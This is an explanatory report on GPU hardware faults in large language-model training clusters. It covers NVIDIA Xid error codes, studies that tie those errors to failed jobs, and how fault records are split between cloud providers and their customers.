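# Hardware fault and interruption logs in large GPU training fleets

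## Why does one failed GPU stop a training job that runs on thousands?

Companies train large language models on clusters of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many arithmetic operations at once), and a single training job can occupy most of a cluster for weeks or months. During that time, parts of the cluster break. The machines log the faults, and the software that runs the job logs when the job stops and restarts. Together these records are the training fleet's fault and interruption logs. An interruption is any event that stops the job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every 2.8 hours, while Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs.

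In a job that runs on 16,384 GPUs, one faulty GPU could stop the other 16,383 because they share the work and must often combine their results.

### From chip to cluster

A training cluster is built from nodes, each of which is a single server. In the cluster that trained Llama 3, each node had two ordinary processors (CPUs) and eight GPUs connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. Two nodes shared a rack and a network switch. Further switches connected 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods made up the cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. The training job used at most two thirds of them.

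Data moves much faster inside a node than between nodes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, reports that in a cluster of 504 newer GPUs, NVLink carries 1.8 terabytes a second, counting both directions, while a node's eight network ports together carry 0.4 terabytes a second each way. A separate network links the nodes to storage, so that reading training data and saving copies of the model do not interfere with traffic between GPUs.

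Fast connections now cover more GPUs. NVIDIA sells a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs, and InfiniBand or Ethernet, the two common kinds of data-centre network, is used only between racks. The largest jobs no longer fit in one building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that spans several buildings, where communication between GPUs in different buildings has 30 times the latency of communication within a rack.

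### One training step

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts slightly in each of many thousands of steps. In each step, the GPUs run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), measure the error in its predictions, and then work backwards to calculate how much each parameter should change and in which direction (the backward pass). This list of corrections is the gradient. Different GPUs process different text and compute different gradients, so the job has to combine them before any GPU updates its copy of the model.

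The combining happens in a collective operation, a data exchange that every GPU in a group must join before any can go on. On NVIDIA hardware the usual software for this is a library called NCCL. Its most important operation here is the all-reduce: each of k GPUs puts in an array of numbers, and all of them get back the same array of sums. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, a page of the NCCL manual, defines the result element by element:

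out[i] = in₀[i] + in₁[i] + … + inₖ₋₁[i]

The GPUs can't finish summing their gradients until every GPU has contributed. NVIDIA warns that if one GPU never makes the call to combine them, the others may hang or crash, or the data may be corrupted. When the sum is complete, every GPU applies the same combined gradient, the copies of the model stay identical, and the next step begins. On Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, a normal step takes about 20 seconds.

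Training of this kind is synchronous: all GPUs finish each step together. Real systems overlap some of the computing with some of the communication, but leaving that aside, the time for a step is roughly

step time = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₖ) + time for the exchange

where t₁ to tₖ are the times that the individual GPUs need for their own share. A slow GPU raises the maximum for all of them. A dead one makes it infinite.

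The delay also spreads during the exchange. NCCL often arranges GPUs in a ring, in which each one receives data from one neighbour and passes it on to the other. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ring of four in which the first GPU sends slowly. The second waits for the first, the third waits for the second, and all four finish late, at the same moment.

### Three ways to split a model

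Large models don't fit in one GPU's memory, so each GPU can't hold a full copy as described so far. Llama 3's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, before counting gradients and the other data that training needs, and each GPU used to train it had 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore combine several kinds of parallelism.

Data parallelism uses several replicas, each a group of GPUs that together hold one full copy of the model. Each replica trains on its own share of the data, and the replicas exchange gradients at the end of every step. Pipeline parallelism divides the model into stages of consecutive layers and places them on different GPUs, so a stage sits idle until the previous one sends its output. Tensor parallelism splits the computation within a layer across GPUs, which must combine their partial results before starting the next layer. Tensor parallelism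 needs the most bandwidth of the three, so engineers usually keep it within a node.

In one phase of its training, Llama 3 used groups of 8 GPUs for tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 replicas, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. If one of those GPUs stops, the other seven in its node cannot complete their current layer. The other 15 pipeline stages then run out of work, which idles the whole replica of 128 GPUs. The remaining 127 replicas process their own text, then wait at the gradient exchange for the stopped replica's gradients. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, trace the same chain of effects for a GPU that is slow but still running.

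Some training methods can carry on without a failed GPU's share of the work by dropping late updates or letting GPUs run out of step with one another. But these methods change how the model learns, and Lin and colleagues note that few teams adopt them for fear of a less accurate model. The software is also an obstacle, since collective communication libraries typically require a complete list of a group's members when they set up the group.

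Meta has nevertheless built a system, described by Salpekar and colleagues, that keeps its largest jobs running when a GPU fails. Only the replica with the failed GPU drops out and restarts. When it returns, it copies the model's current state from a healthy replica and contributes a gradient of zeros for one step, after which all replicas match again. They tested recovery on 98,000 GPUs. Stopping the whole job after a single fault is therefore a property of the usual design, and it could become less common.

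### From the fault to the restart

Deng and colleagues describe a training job at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in which a GPU became defective partway through. Almost at once, every process in the job got stuck on network communication, but no machine printed an error. A timeout ended the job ten minutes later. The engineers could not identify the faulty machine from the records, and they reproduced the problem only after running a test job on several machines for more than six hours. Such rapid stalls are typical, and Deng and colleagues found that these anomalies can spread across a whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds.

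The ten minutes come from a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used framework for training code. NCCL does not check for stuck collectives itself, so PyTorch adds a watchdog, a background thread that periodically checks whether each collective has finished. If a collective runs past a set limit, the watchdog raises an error that ends the process. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, a 2026 post on how Meta diagnoses these errors, gives the default limit as ten minutes. Other limits are common. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions timeouts of 30 or 60 minutes, during which a hung job writes no logs, while Meta's replica-based system times out after 60 seconds, about three normal steps. A short limit saves time after a real failure, but it also kills jobs in which some GPUs were only late. *FFTrainer* (2025), a proposal for faster recovery, describes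 this trade-off.

A timeout is weak evidence of broken hardware. In Meta's fleet, network or hardware problems caused only 20 to 30 percent of these errors. More than 60 percent began on the CPU side, for instance when one process was still loading data or had taken a different branch in the code and never joined the collective. The GPU that first reports the timeout is rarely the one at fault. (Three of the four training systems behind these figures serve recommendation models, so the split for language models alone may differ.)

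Many failures are easier to diagnose than this because the process on the affected node crashes or the GPU's driver writes a fault code to the system log. Whoever runs the machines can then act at once. At ByteDance, detecting such an explicit failure takes about a minute, and locating its source takes another 2 to 15 minutes.

Replacing a failed node means restarting the whole job. In synchronous training, a new member requires new connections across the entire group, and every GPU has to return to the same point in the training. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which documents the training of a 65-billion-parameter model, describes a modest run on 60 nodes (480 GPUs), with four more nodes in reserve. After a hardware failure, the team replaced the bad node with a reserve node and relaunched the job from its most recent checkpoint, which also restarted the 59 healthy nodes.

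That point is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state: the parameters, the running records kept by the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), and the job's position in the training data. The job has to repeat any work it did after the last checkpoint. Meta's system for 100,000 GPUs writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. If faults strike at random within that interval, a job that restarts from the stored copy repeats about 17 minutes of work on average. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the loss, but saving can pause the GPUs, and on the Llama 3 cluster the bursts of writing briefly saturated the storage network. Engineers measure the combined effect of stops, restarts and repeated work as effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which the job makes progress that it keeps. For Llama 3, it was more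 than 90 percent.

### Planned stops, slow GPUs and wrong results

Many interruptions are not caused by faults. Of the 466 interruptions to Llama 3's training, Meta had planned 47, for work such as firmware upgrades and changes to the configuration or dataset; the other 419 were unexpected. ByteDance has a separate category for manual restarts, in which engineers stop a job to change its code or data. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 of these in three months, about one in six of all recorded incidents. Meta would count at least some of them as planned interruptions. In *TrainMover* (2024), which proposes a way to keep jobs running through interruptions, the planned category also includes network trouble that leaves a job running slowly until the operator intervenes. Counts from two companies are therefore hard to compare unless their categories match.

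Some faults slow a training job without stopping it. A fail-slow fault leaves a component working below its normal speed, and the other GPUs have to wait for the slowest one. Health checks often miss these faults, according to *Guard* (2026), a study of slow nodes in large training jobs. In one of its examples, repairing a degraded communication path cut the time for each step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds, or about 3 percent. Lablup's operators had no measurements of individual steps and found their slow nodes only by noticing that some sessions ran slower than others.

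A slow job is still weak evidence of a faulty machine. Lin and colleagues examined 3,079 ByteDance jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and found that stragglers, GPUs that lag behind the rest, made 42.5 percent of the jobs at least 10 percent slower. Hardware was seldom the cause. Much of the delay came from uneven division of work between pipeline stages, batches with texts of uneven length, and pauses while the software freed unused memory.

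Silent data corruption is even harder to find. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines it as wrong results from faulty hardware with no indication of an error. The all-reduce makes the source harder to trace, because one wrong gradient enters the sum and every GPU receives the same wrong total. The replicas still agree, so comparing them after the exchange doesn't show where the error began. In one Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors of this general kind to seven machines, and some investigations took days.

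A cloud provider often cannot look inside a customer's training job when something goes wrong, as a company training on its own machines can. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes how the provider usually knows which machines each customer has rented, but not how many jobs the customer is running or which machines each job uses. Jiang and colleagues worked this out from network traffic. A provider may also notice cruder signs, such as one node failing, a few hundred others going idle in the same second, and how long they all take to start work again. How much could the provider learn from those signs alone about the size of the job and whether its machines were training in step?

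## What do the logs record when hardware fails?

When a faulty GPU stops a job, the cause often appears in the log of the node's operating system. On NVIDIA hardware it takes the form of an Xid error, a numbered fault message from the GPU's driver, which is the program that lets the operating system control the GPU. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* gives this example:

NVRM: Xid (PCI:0000:5a:00): 79, GPU has fallen off the bus.

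The letters NVRM mark a message from NVIDIA's driver. The brackets contain the GPU's address on PCI Express (PCIe), which connects the GPU to the rest of its server. The address has a domain (0000), a bus (5a, a hexadecimal number) and a device (00). The code, 79, and a short description follow. The operating system's log adds the time, and many driver versions also insert the number and name of the process that was using the GPU. That process may be unrelated to the fault.

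GPUs in different servers can have the same PCIe address, so a log that covers a whole cluster must also include the node's name. Together, the name and address identify only a slot, and operators sometimes move GPUs between slots. According to NVIDIA's *Xid Errors*, an older guide to the codes, the line before the first Xid contains the GPU's permanent identifier, which an operator can use to recognise the GPU if it moves to another server.

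### What the codes mean

The older guide sorts the possible causes of each code into seven types: the hardware, the driver, the user's program, corrupted system memory, the bus, heat, and corrupted GPU memory. It lists five of these types for code 79, six for code 119, and all seven for code 13, a general exception in the GPU's processing engine.

The table combines advice from that guide, NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* (2024) and, for the newest codes, the Xid Catalog. Draining a node means letting its current jobs finish while sending it no new ones.

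| Xid | What the driver has detected | NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Access to an invalid memory address | Run the program in a debugger |
| 43 | Software fault that forces a program to end | Debug the program; the GPU is healthy |
| 45 | Program aborted, or another fault nearby | No action |
| 48 | Uncorrectable memory error | If 63 or 64 follows, drain the node and reset the GPU; otherwise run hardware diagnostics |
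| 63 | Faulty memory row marked for replacement | If 94 accompanies it, restart the program; reset the GPU when convenient |
| 64 | Failure to replace a faulty row | Reboot the node immediately |
| 74 | NVLink error | Reset the GPU or reboot the node; check the connections |
| 79 | GPU unreachable over PCIe | Drain the node and report the GPU to the vendor |
| 94 | Memory error contained to one program | Restart that program; reset the GPU when convenient |
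| 95 | Memory error not contained | Reboot the node immediately |
| 119 | No reply from the GPU system processor | If the error persists, reset the GPU or power-cycle the node |
| 144–150 | NVLink error with a sub-code | Decode the message, then look up the action |

Xid 79 means the driver tried to reach the GPU over PCIe and could not. The cause is often a failed PCIe link, but a failing GPU or a driver problem can produce the same message. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied such errors on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 448 A100 GPUs and 608 newer H100s. They attribute many of the Xid 79 errors to loose connections or to contacts that failed after repeated heating and cooling. In over 99 percent of cases, the same error soon came back and the GPU became unusable.

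The driver logs Xid 119 when the GPU system processor, a small processor on the GPU that takes over some of the driver's work, does not reply to a request in time. Faulty firmware can cause this, and Delta's engineers also noticed a strong correlation with heavy machine-learning benchmarks. The driver logged 3,857 of these errors on the A100s in 895 days, compared with three on the H100s in 146 days. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to newer drivers and a design that joins each H100 closely to a CPU. Most H100s in training fleets do not have this design, so the improvement may be smaller for them.

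Xid 74 reports an NVLink error, which can come from the link or from the device at its far end. If one GPU fails, a healthy GPU connected to it may log Xid 74 because the link between them went down. The message contains a row of hexadecimal numbers whose individual bits narrow down the fault. NVIDIA associates bits 4 and 5 of the first number with a likely hardware problem, and bits 21 and 22 with a weak signal, which calls for checking the connectors. NVLink also corrects many errors by checking each packet of data and resending damaged ones.

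Codes 144 to 150 describe NVLink faults in more detail. An operator has to match the sub-code, bit pattern and severity against a worksheet in the Xid Catalog, and which version of the worksheet's encoding applies depends on the driver. The Catalog covers the A100 generation and later. Because the right response to a code can depend on which others came with it, the Catalog also has rules for combinations of codes. The operator tries these rules in order of priority until one fits completely. Some rules refer to Xid 154, a separate message that contains the recovery action.

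### From a flipped bit to a new GPU

Memory faults have the most codes because the hardware has several ways to recover from them. GPU memory uses an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores check bits with the data so that the hardware can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two.

The GPU corrects a single wrong bit without harming the job and adds one to a counter, which an operator can read with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool. The driver logs no Xid for an individual correction, but a high rate of corrections produces Xid 92.

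When two bits in a group are wrong, the GPU can no longer reconstruct the data, and the driver logs Xid 48. The driver also treats repeated single-bit errors at one location as uncorrectable, but doesn't log Xid 48 for them. Cui and colleagues found that only one of the 34 uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's A100s was a double-bit error, compared with 17 of 24 on its H100s. Counting only Xid 48 would therefore have missed nearly all the uncorrectable errors on the A100s.

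The A100 and later GPUs next try to keep the wrong data from spreading by ending the program that was using the faulty address. They also take the affected page of memory out of use. If the error is contained, the driver logs Xid 94 and other programs on the GPU keep running. If not, the driver logs Xid 95, and nothing can safely restart until someone resets the GPU. On a GPU split into partitions, the operator lets the work in the other partitions finish before resetting it.

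Containment keeps the GPU in service, but the training job still loses one of its processes and has to go back to a checkpoint. Cui and colleagues report that recovery mechanisms limited the effect of 92 percent of uncorrectable memory errors on the H100s, by which they mean that the GPU remained usable.

The permanent repair is row remapping. Each memory bank has spare rows, and the driver marks a faulty row to be replaced with a spare and logs Xid 63. The replacement takes effect only at the next GPU reset. If the bank has no spares left, the remapping fails and the driver logs Xid 64. On Delta, an H100 can remap at most 512 rows, the same as an A100, although the H100 has 96 GB of memory and the A100 has 40 GB. All 34 remappings on the A100s succeeded. On the H100s, over a much shorter period, 16 succeeded and 8 failed.

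A GPU that keeps failing to remap needs replacing. Delta's operators replaced two H100s for this reason in 146 days. An operator usually has to run NVIDIA's field diagnostic, the company's most thorough hardware test, before returning a GPU to the vendor.

### Broken hardware or a customer's bug?

The driver logs the error that occurred on the GPU, but quite different causes can produce the same error. For example, it logs Xid 31 when a program tries to use a memory address that doesn't belong to it and the GPU's memory management unit blocks the access. The cause is usually a programming mistake, but a driver bug or a bit flipped on its way to the GPU can produce the same bad address. NVIDIA warns that corruption on the PCIe connection or in GPU memory could alter any command and so cause almost any error.

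Delta's A100s, for example, logged 77 communication errors with the unit that manages the GPU's power and clock speeds, and 88 percent of those errors led to an Xid 31 shortly afterwards. In these cases the hardware was at fault, not the program. They made up only about 68 of the 8,863 Xid 31 errors on the A100s, or less than 1 percent. Other hardware faults may have caused some of the rest without leaving a separate record.

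NVIDIA's older guide describes Xid 31 as typically an application bug, but its 2024 guidelines list the code as a suspected hardware problem, with instructions to contact the vendor. The 2024 wording is the same as the older guide's general advice for suspected hardware problems, so it could be a copying mistake. An operator who followed the 2024 advice would send many healthy GPUs for testing.

Codes 43 and 45 suggest more clearly that the GPU itself is not faulty. Xid 43 means that a program has hit a software fault and must end, and NVIDIA states that the GPU remains healthy. The driver logs Xid 45 when it cleans up after a program is aborted, for instance because a user pressed Control-C or the system killed the process. When a large training job fails, the system may have to kill the processes that are still waiting, so a fault on one node can lead to Xid 45 entries for healthy GPUs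 on many others.

To tell a bug from a hardware fault, the operator can test the suspect GPU and then run the same program on other GPUs. The cause is probably a bug if the error recurs on the other GPUs, and probably a hardware fault if it recurs only on the suspect one. For Xid 13, NVIDIA recommends roughly this order, running the hardware diagnostics first and debugging the application if they find nothing. However, an intermittent fault can pass every test, and the second step requires the program, which a cloud provider normally doesn't have.

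### Records from outside the GPU driver

In many servers, the GPUs' NVLink connections run through chips called NVSwitches. These have their own driver, which writes SXid errors to the same system log. An SXid error can abort running jobs and prevent new ones from starting, depending on its severity and the port it affects. Fabric Manager, the NVIDIA program that configures the switches, keeps a separate log.

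The network between nodes has its own hardware and its own records. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100 GPUs at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It reports 292 memory, network and lost-GPU faults in the six months to March 2024, excluding NVLink errors. Of these, 89 were failures of InfiniBand network links, 54 were errors in the CPUs' memory, and most of the others were row remappings on GPUs. Link failures could happen at any time and sometimes came in bursts. Most days with any link failures had between one and three, but three days between May and July 2023 had ten each.

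Information about whether a job survived comes from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to nodes, not from these logs. Delta uses a common scheduler called Slurm, which stores each job's start and end times, nodes, resources used, launch command, and exit code, a number that is zero if the program ended normally.

An incident reported by Cui and colleagues shows how the driver's log can help explain a failure in the scheduler's log. On 6 November 2024, at 02:08:03, the driver logged Xid 48, a memory error, on an H100 in the node gh083. At 02:08:14 the scheduler recorded that job 124966, which had run on that node for almost 23 hours, had ended with exit status 1. This status shows only that the program failed, and the memory error 11 seconds earlier is the likely reason. The node took its next job at 21:39, about 19 and a half hours after the error. After another memory error on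 an H100, however, a reboot put the node back in service in two minutes.

Operators also collect regular measurements. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads each GPU's temperature, power, clock speed and utilization, and Delta stores these readings once a minute. They show a GPU going idle after its job fails, but they are too infrequent to show which of two GPUs stopped first.

### Faults that leave no Xid

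The driver logs an Xid only when it detects an error on the GPU, so many problems that harm a training job produce no Xid. For example, a PCIe link can drop to a lower speed or use fewer of its lanes. The GPU stays reachable, so the driver does not log Xid 79, but data arrive more slowly and delay the job. NVIDIA recommends checking the speed and width of these links before or after each job.

A node can also lose its network adapter, which is a separate device with its own driver. All eight GPUs may still work while the node has no connection to the rest of the job. The evidence is then in the adapter's messages, in the operating system's PCIe log, or at the network switch.

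Most other fail-slow faults go unlogged in the same way. A hot GPU lowers its clock speed to prevent damage and continues to give correct results. NVIDIA suggests finding slow network paths by timing an all-reduce between pairs of nodes. If one pair takes longer than the others, the operator tests each of its nodes with a different partner to see which one causes the delay. DCGM has a longer set of tests for the GPUs themselves, which takes about 30 minutes. These tests need idle machines, so an operator has to take nodes out of use to look for faults that may not be there.

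Silent data corruption, by definition, leaves no log message. ECC protects data stored in memory, but it cannot detect that a faulty arithmetic circuit computed a wrong value before the value was stored. An and colleagues encountered both calculation errors and memory errors that ECC had not detected. The errors first showed up in training, as a sudden increase in the gradient, a sharp rise in the model's error, or a failure to converge. DeepSeek therefore tests its nodes every week by checking every byte of GPU memory and running large matrix multiplications with the memory full.

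### A year of Xid errors at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, logged 12,970 Xid errors in about a year up to early 2024. NVLink errors (Xid 74) made up 43 percent. The four codes that usually indicate software problems (13, 31, 43 and 45) made up another 55 percent. The remaining 335 errors, or 2.6 percent, included all the memory errors and every case of a GPU falling off the bus.

These figures come from servers with an unusual design. DeepSeek bought GPUs on PCIe cards and later joined them in pairs with plug-in connectors called NVLink bridges, which An and colleagues blame for the many NVLink errors. Servers with NVSwitches don't have these bridges. The GPUs are also at least two generations behind the newest hardware, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The gap between errors and failures is more useful. A log with thousands of Xid errors may contain only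 a few dozen that indicate a broken GPU. Xid 79, for example, appeared 37 times.

A single fault can fill a log with copies of the same message, which widens that gap. Cui and colleagues merged identical messages from one GPU if each came within 5 seconds of the previous one. Even after merging, 1,922 NVLink errors remained for Delta's A100s, but only 80 jobs encountered one.

### Which errors end jobs?

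Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, an earlier version of the Delta study, calculated for each code the probability that a job fails when it meets the error:

probability of failure = jobs that met the error and failed / all jobs that met the error

The scheduler records when a job failed but not why. The researchers therefore attributed a failure to the GPU whenever the driver had logged a GPU error in the 20 seconds before it. If the driver had logged several error codes, they counted the job under each one. The table lists their results beside DeepSeek's counts. A dash means the study gives no figure.

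| Xid | Errors at DeepSeek | Failed jobs, Delta A100 | Failed jobs, Delta H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2,487 | 3,206 of 3,543 (90%) | 93 of 126 (74%) |
| 43 | 4,342 | – | – |
| 45 | 240 | – | – |
| 48 | 2 | – | 5 of 5 |
| 63 | 245 | – | 2 of 2 |
| 64 | 2 | – | 3 of 3 |
| 74 | 5,521 | 43 of 80 (54%) | – |
| 79 | 37 | – | – |
| 94 | 13 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 95 | 17 | – | – |
| 119 | 1 | 31 of 31 | – |

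The samples for memory errors are tiny. At the usual 95 percent confidence, five failures out of five are compatible with a true failure probability as low as 55 percent. The result for Xid 119 is firmer. The result for Xid 74 is the most surprising, since nearly half the jobs that met an NVLink error finished normally. Cui and colleagues suggest that many of those jobs were not using the link. A large language model with tensor parallelism uses NVLink in every layer, so it might fail more often after such an error.

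Xid 31 is a bigger problem for the 20-second rule, and it accounts for more than 95 percent of the failures that the rule attributes to GPU errors. If a programmer's mistake produces a bad address and the program crashes a second later, the rule attributes the crash to the GPU. The researchers left out codes 13 and 43 because users' programs usually cause them, but they kept 31, which users' programs also often cause. Their count of 3,359 jobs that failed after GPU errors is therefore a poor estimate of how many jobs failed because of broken hardware. Even that count is only about 2 percent of all failed jobs on Delta's GPU nodes.

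The rule can also miss real hardware failures. A training job that hangs after a GPU fault may not end until its communication timeout expires, and by then the GPU error is usually far outside the 20-second window. The study also leaves out failed jobs that the scheduler had not yet ended.

The rule was unlikely to pick up coincidental errors on Delta, where 74 percent of jobs used a single GPU and only 22 of 1.4 million used more than 256. An A100 node there logged a serious error about once every 154 hours. If such errors came at random, the chance of a single node logging one in a given 20 seconds would be about 1 in 28,000. For a job on 2,000 nodes with the same error rate, it would be about 1 in 14. Someone who applied the rule to a very large training job would often blame a GPU error for a stop it did not cause, unless they also checked which node had failed first.

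Even a better rule would depend on a log that is only partly understood. Cui and colleagues note that the driver logs different errors inconsistently and that they could not verify exactly when it writes each message. Their method also required both the driver's messages and the scheduler's job records for the same machines, and a provider and its customer may hold these records separately.

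## Who can read these logs when the machines are rented?

A company that trains on its own cluster can read every fault record the cluster produces, from the GPU driver's messages to the scheduler's list of failed jobs. When the machines are rented, these records are split between the provider and the customer. The split depends mainly on who runs the operating system on each node, because the GPU driver writes its Xid errors to that system's log.

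### Virtual machines and whole servers

Large clouds usually rent out GPUs as part of a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs on a physical server called the host. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on the host, can pass a GPU through to a virtual machine, whose operating system then controls it directly. The customer installs NVIDIA's driver in that operating system, so Xid errors go to the customer's log. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* therefore tells customers to search their own system logs for Xid codes. Huawei Cloud's *What Can I Do If an Xid Error Is Displayed* also tells customers to search the log, move the work off the machine, collect the fault information and contact technical support.

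Google nevertheless detects some Xid errors itself. According to its guide, it sends machines for repair when a code, such as 74, 79 or 140, points to a probable hardware failure. Some other codes can come from either software or hardware, so Google looks for patterns and doesn't act on every occurrence. The guide doesn't describe how the codes get from the customer's log to Google. Technically possible routes include a monitoring program inside the virtual machine, a copy of its console output, and a query to the GPU's firmware. The hypervisor could also read the log from the virtual machine's memory, unless the hardware encrypts that memory.

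The same guide divides the work between Google and the customer by error code. After an uncorrectable memory error (Xid 48), the customer stops the job and resets the GPUs or reboots the virtual machine. Google monitors the GPU and replaces it if it has used up its spare memory rows or passed a lifetime limit for cache errors. When a GPU falls off the bus (Xid 79), Google detects this and sends the machine to repair. Google normally does nothing about Xid 13 and 31, and it investigates Xid 119 only if the customer files a support case. The guide is inconsistent about NVLink errors (Xid 74), since the text says repair is automatic but the table of responses lists no action by Google.

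Smaller providers can have a more detailed view. VESSL, an AI cloud company, shows customers a status, based partly on Xid errors, for each GPU in a rented cluster of virtual machines. It also checks the node's InfiniBand connection and refreshes the combined status about once a minute. VESSL raises an alarm when a row remapping fails or the driver finds fewer than eight GPUs on a node.

Some providers rent out whole servers without a hypervisor, which is called bare metal. The customer then runs the only operating system on the server's main processors, and the provider can't gather information through a hypervisor. If the customer also declines to run the provider's monitoring software, the provider may not learn of an Xid error until the customer reports it. The public version of NVIDIA's Xid Catalog now lists actions for the "tenant" and refers the tenant to support when a repair needs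 access that only the provider has.

### Managed services and owned fleets

In a managed service, the provider also runs some of the software the training job depends on. This is often the scheduler Slurm, or Kubernetes, which starts programs on a cluster's nodes and can restart them elsewhere if a node fails.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, has a dashboard that shows the number of Xid errors on each node. When a node has a hardware fault, the company's software also drains it and starts diagnosing it without waiting for the customer, as CoreWeave's *How do I interpret GPU health events?* explains. Some of CoreWeave's tests require exclusive use of the GPU. Its *Ask an Engineer* describes running these mostly when a node first enters service, but also on working nodes that customers leave idle, so CoreWeave must have some way to tell an idle node from a busy one.

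Nebius, another specialist, monitors the training job more closely. According to Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training*, its background checks collect Xid errors, ECC errors, the state and error counts of InfiniBand links, and timeouts or hangs in NCCL collectives. Its managed version of Slurm adds information about each job, and Nebius can alert a customer when a training job fails or stalls. It therefore doesn't have to infer from a group of idle machines that a job has stopped.

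Xid codes can also leave the node through Kubernetes. Kubernetes' *GPU health checking* describes a driver add-on that publishes an Xid error's code next to the affected GPU in the cluster's device inventory. One example from July 2026 has the code 43 and a time accurate to the second. In a managed Kubernetes service, the provider normally runs the database that stores this inventory. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU health check failures* shows that customers of Google's managed clusters can also search for Xid messages in Google's hosted logging service. In both cases the provider's machines store the codes, and contract and privacy law determine whether its staff may read them.

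A company that owns its fleet can combine all of these records, as Cui and colleagues did with the driver's and scheduler's logs on Delta. NVIDIA (2026) now offers an open-source tool for doing this routinely, NVIDIA Attribution, which combines a job's logs with measurements and scheduler data on the operator's own cluster. In October 2026, the company launched Minerva, a larger product that takes the same approach at the scale of a data centre. According to *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026), it maps the GPUs, network adapters, switches and cables, together with the jobs running on them, so that an operator can trace a slow job to the component responsible. A cloud provider could build most of that map from its own equipment, but it would need data from the scheduler, or a substitute, to add the jobs.

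### Records from outside the customer's system

Several of a provider's monitoring tools work independently of the customer's operating system, an approach called out-of-band monitoring. The main one is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server that keeps running when the main system is down. The provider can keep control of it even on a bare-metal server.

According to the server maker DataON, the controller can always read a GPU's temperature, power draw and serial number from the GPU's firmware, but it can read utilization only after the operating system has loaded NVIDIA's driver. During a reboot, the request for utilization fails, and the controller records an error in its event log. DataON tells customers to expect these entries at every reboot and not to treat them as faults. The entries are useless for finding broken GPUs, but they show when the server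 restarted.

DataON's advice concerns servers whose owner also controls the operating system. If a cloud provider passes the GPU through to a customer's virtual machine, the customer's driver starts the GPU instead, and the controller should in principle be able to read the GPU's utilization in the same way. Even if it couldn't, temperature and power would show roughly whether the GPU was working.

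Network switches record when a link goes down, how many packets arrive damaged and how much traffic passes through each port. The provider often has better evidence of network faults than the customer, who may see only that a collective timed out. Nebius counts network and storage failures among the problems customers are least able to see. On systems where NVLink connects several servers, the NVLink switches can also be outside any one customer machine. Google Cloud lets customers of its A4X systems report a whole block of hosts as faulty, for example when a problem affects one of these switches.

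Storage servers can record which machines read or write data, when, and how much. If a job saves its checkpoints to the provider's storage, the provider could see many machines start writing at about the same time without opening any of the files. A customer who saves them to disks inside the nodes would leave much less of a trace. Power meters are less precise because a meter on a rack's supply measures everything in the rack together, though it can show a sudden drop when the rack's GPUs go idle. A provider could technically use either record to follow a customer's job, whereas the uses of Xid and ECC data described above are documented.

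Customers usually can't check these records. In an article on its DGX Cloud service, NVIDIA describes most health checks, system logs and measurements as opaque to end users and hard for them to use in a first diagnosis. NVIDIA's engineers have had the same difficulty when they were customers of other clouds. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026) name "invisible" states of the underlying hardware as one of the main challenges of running more than 10,000 GPUs on these clouds.

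Google has gone furthest in automating the provider's side of the diagnosis. *고장 난 GPU, AI가 먼저 원인 찾는다⋯구글, 서버 수리시간 18% 단축* (최, 2026), a Korean news report, describes an internal system called HardwareDx, which maps the connections between a server's parts and attaches sensor readings, bandwidth tests and error logs to each part. If two GPUs disappear at once and both connect through the same PCIe switch, HardwareDx treats the switch as the most likely cause. Google compared the system with its older rules on live repairs, including 225 repairs of H100 machines, and average repair time for the H100 machines fell by 18.3 percent. HardwareDx looks for broken parts, so it doesn't need data on which customer's job was running.

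### Monitoring agents

An agent is a small monitoring program that runs inside the customer's system. How much the provider learns from it depends on what it measures and where it sends the results.

Microsoft's basic checks on an Azure machine cover whether its operating system has finished booting and, if the customer has installed an extension, whether the machine still exchanges heartbeats with its host. Heartbeats are short messages that show only that the system is running, so they would continue while a training job hung. Microsoft's *cyclecloud-healthagent* is more thorough, running light checks alongside a job and heavier ones when the node has no job. On Azure's managed Kubernetes service, Microsoft also supports Node Problem Detector, which adds GPU faults to the node's status.

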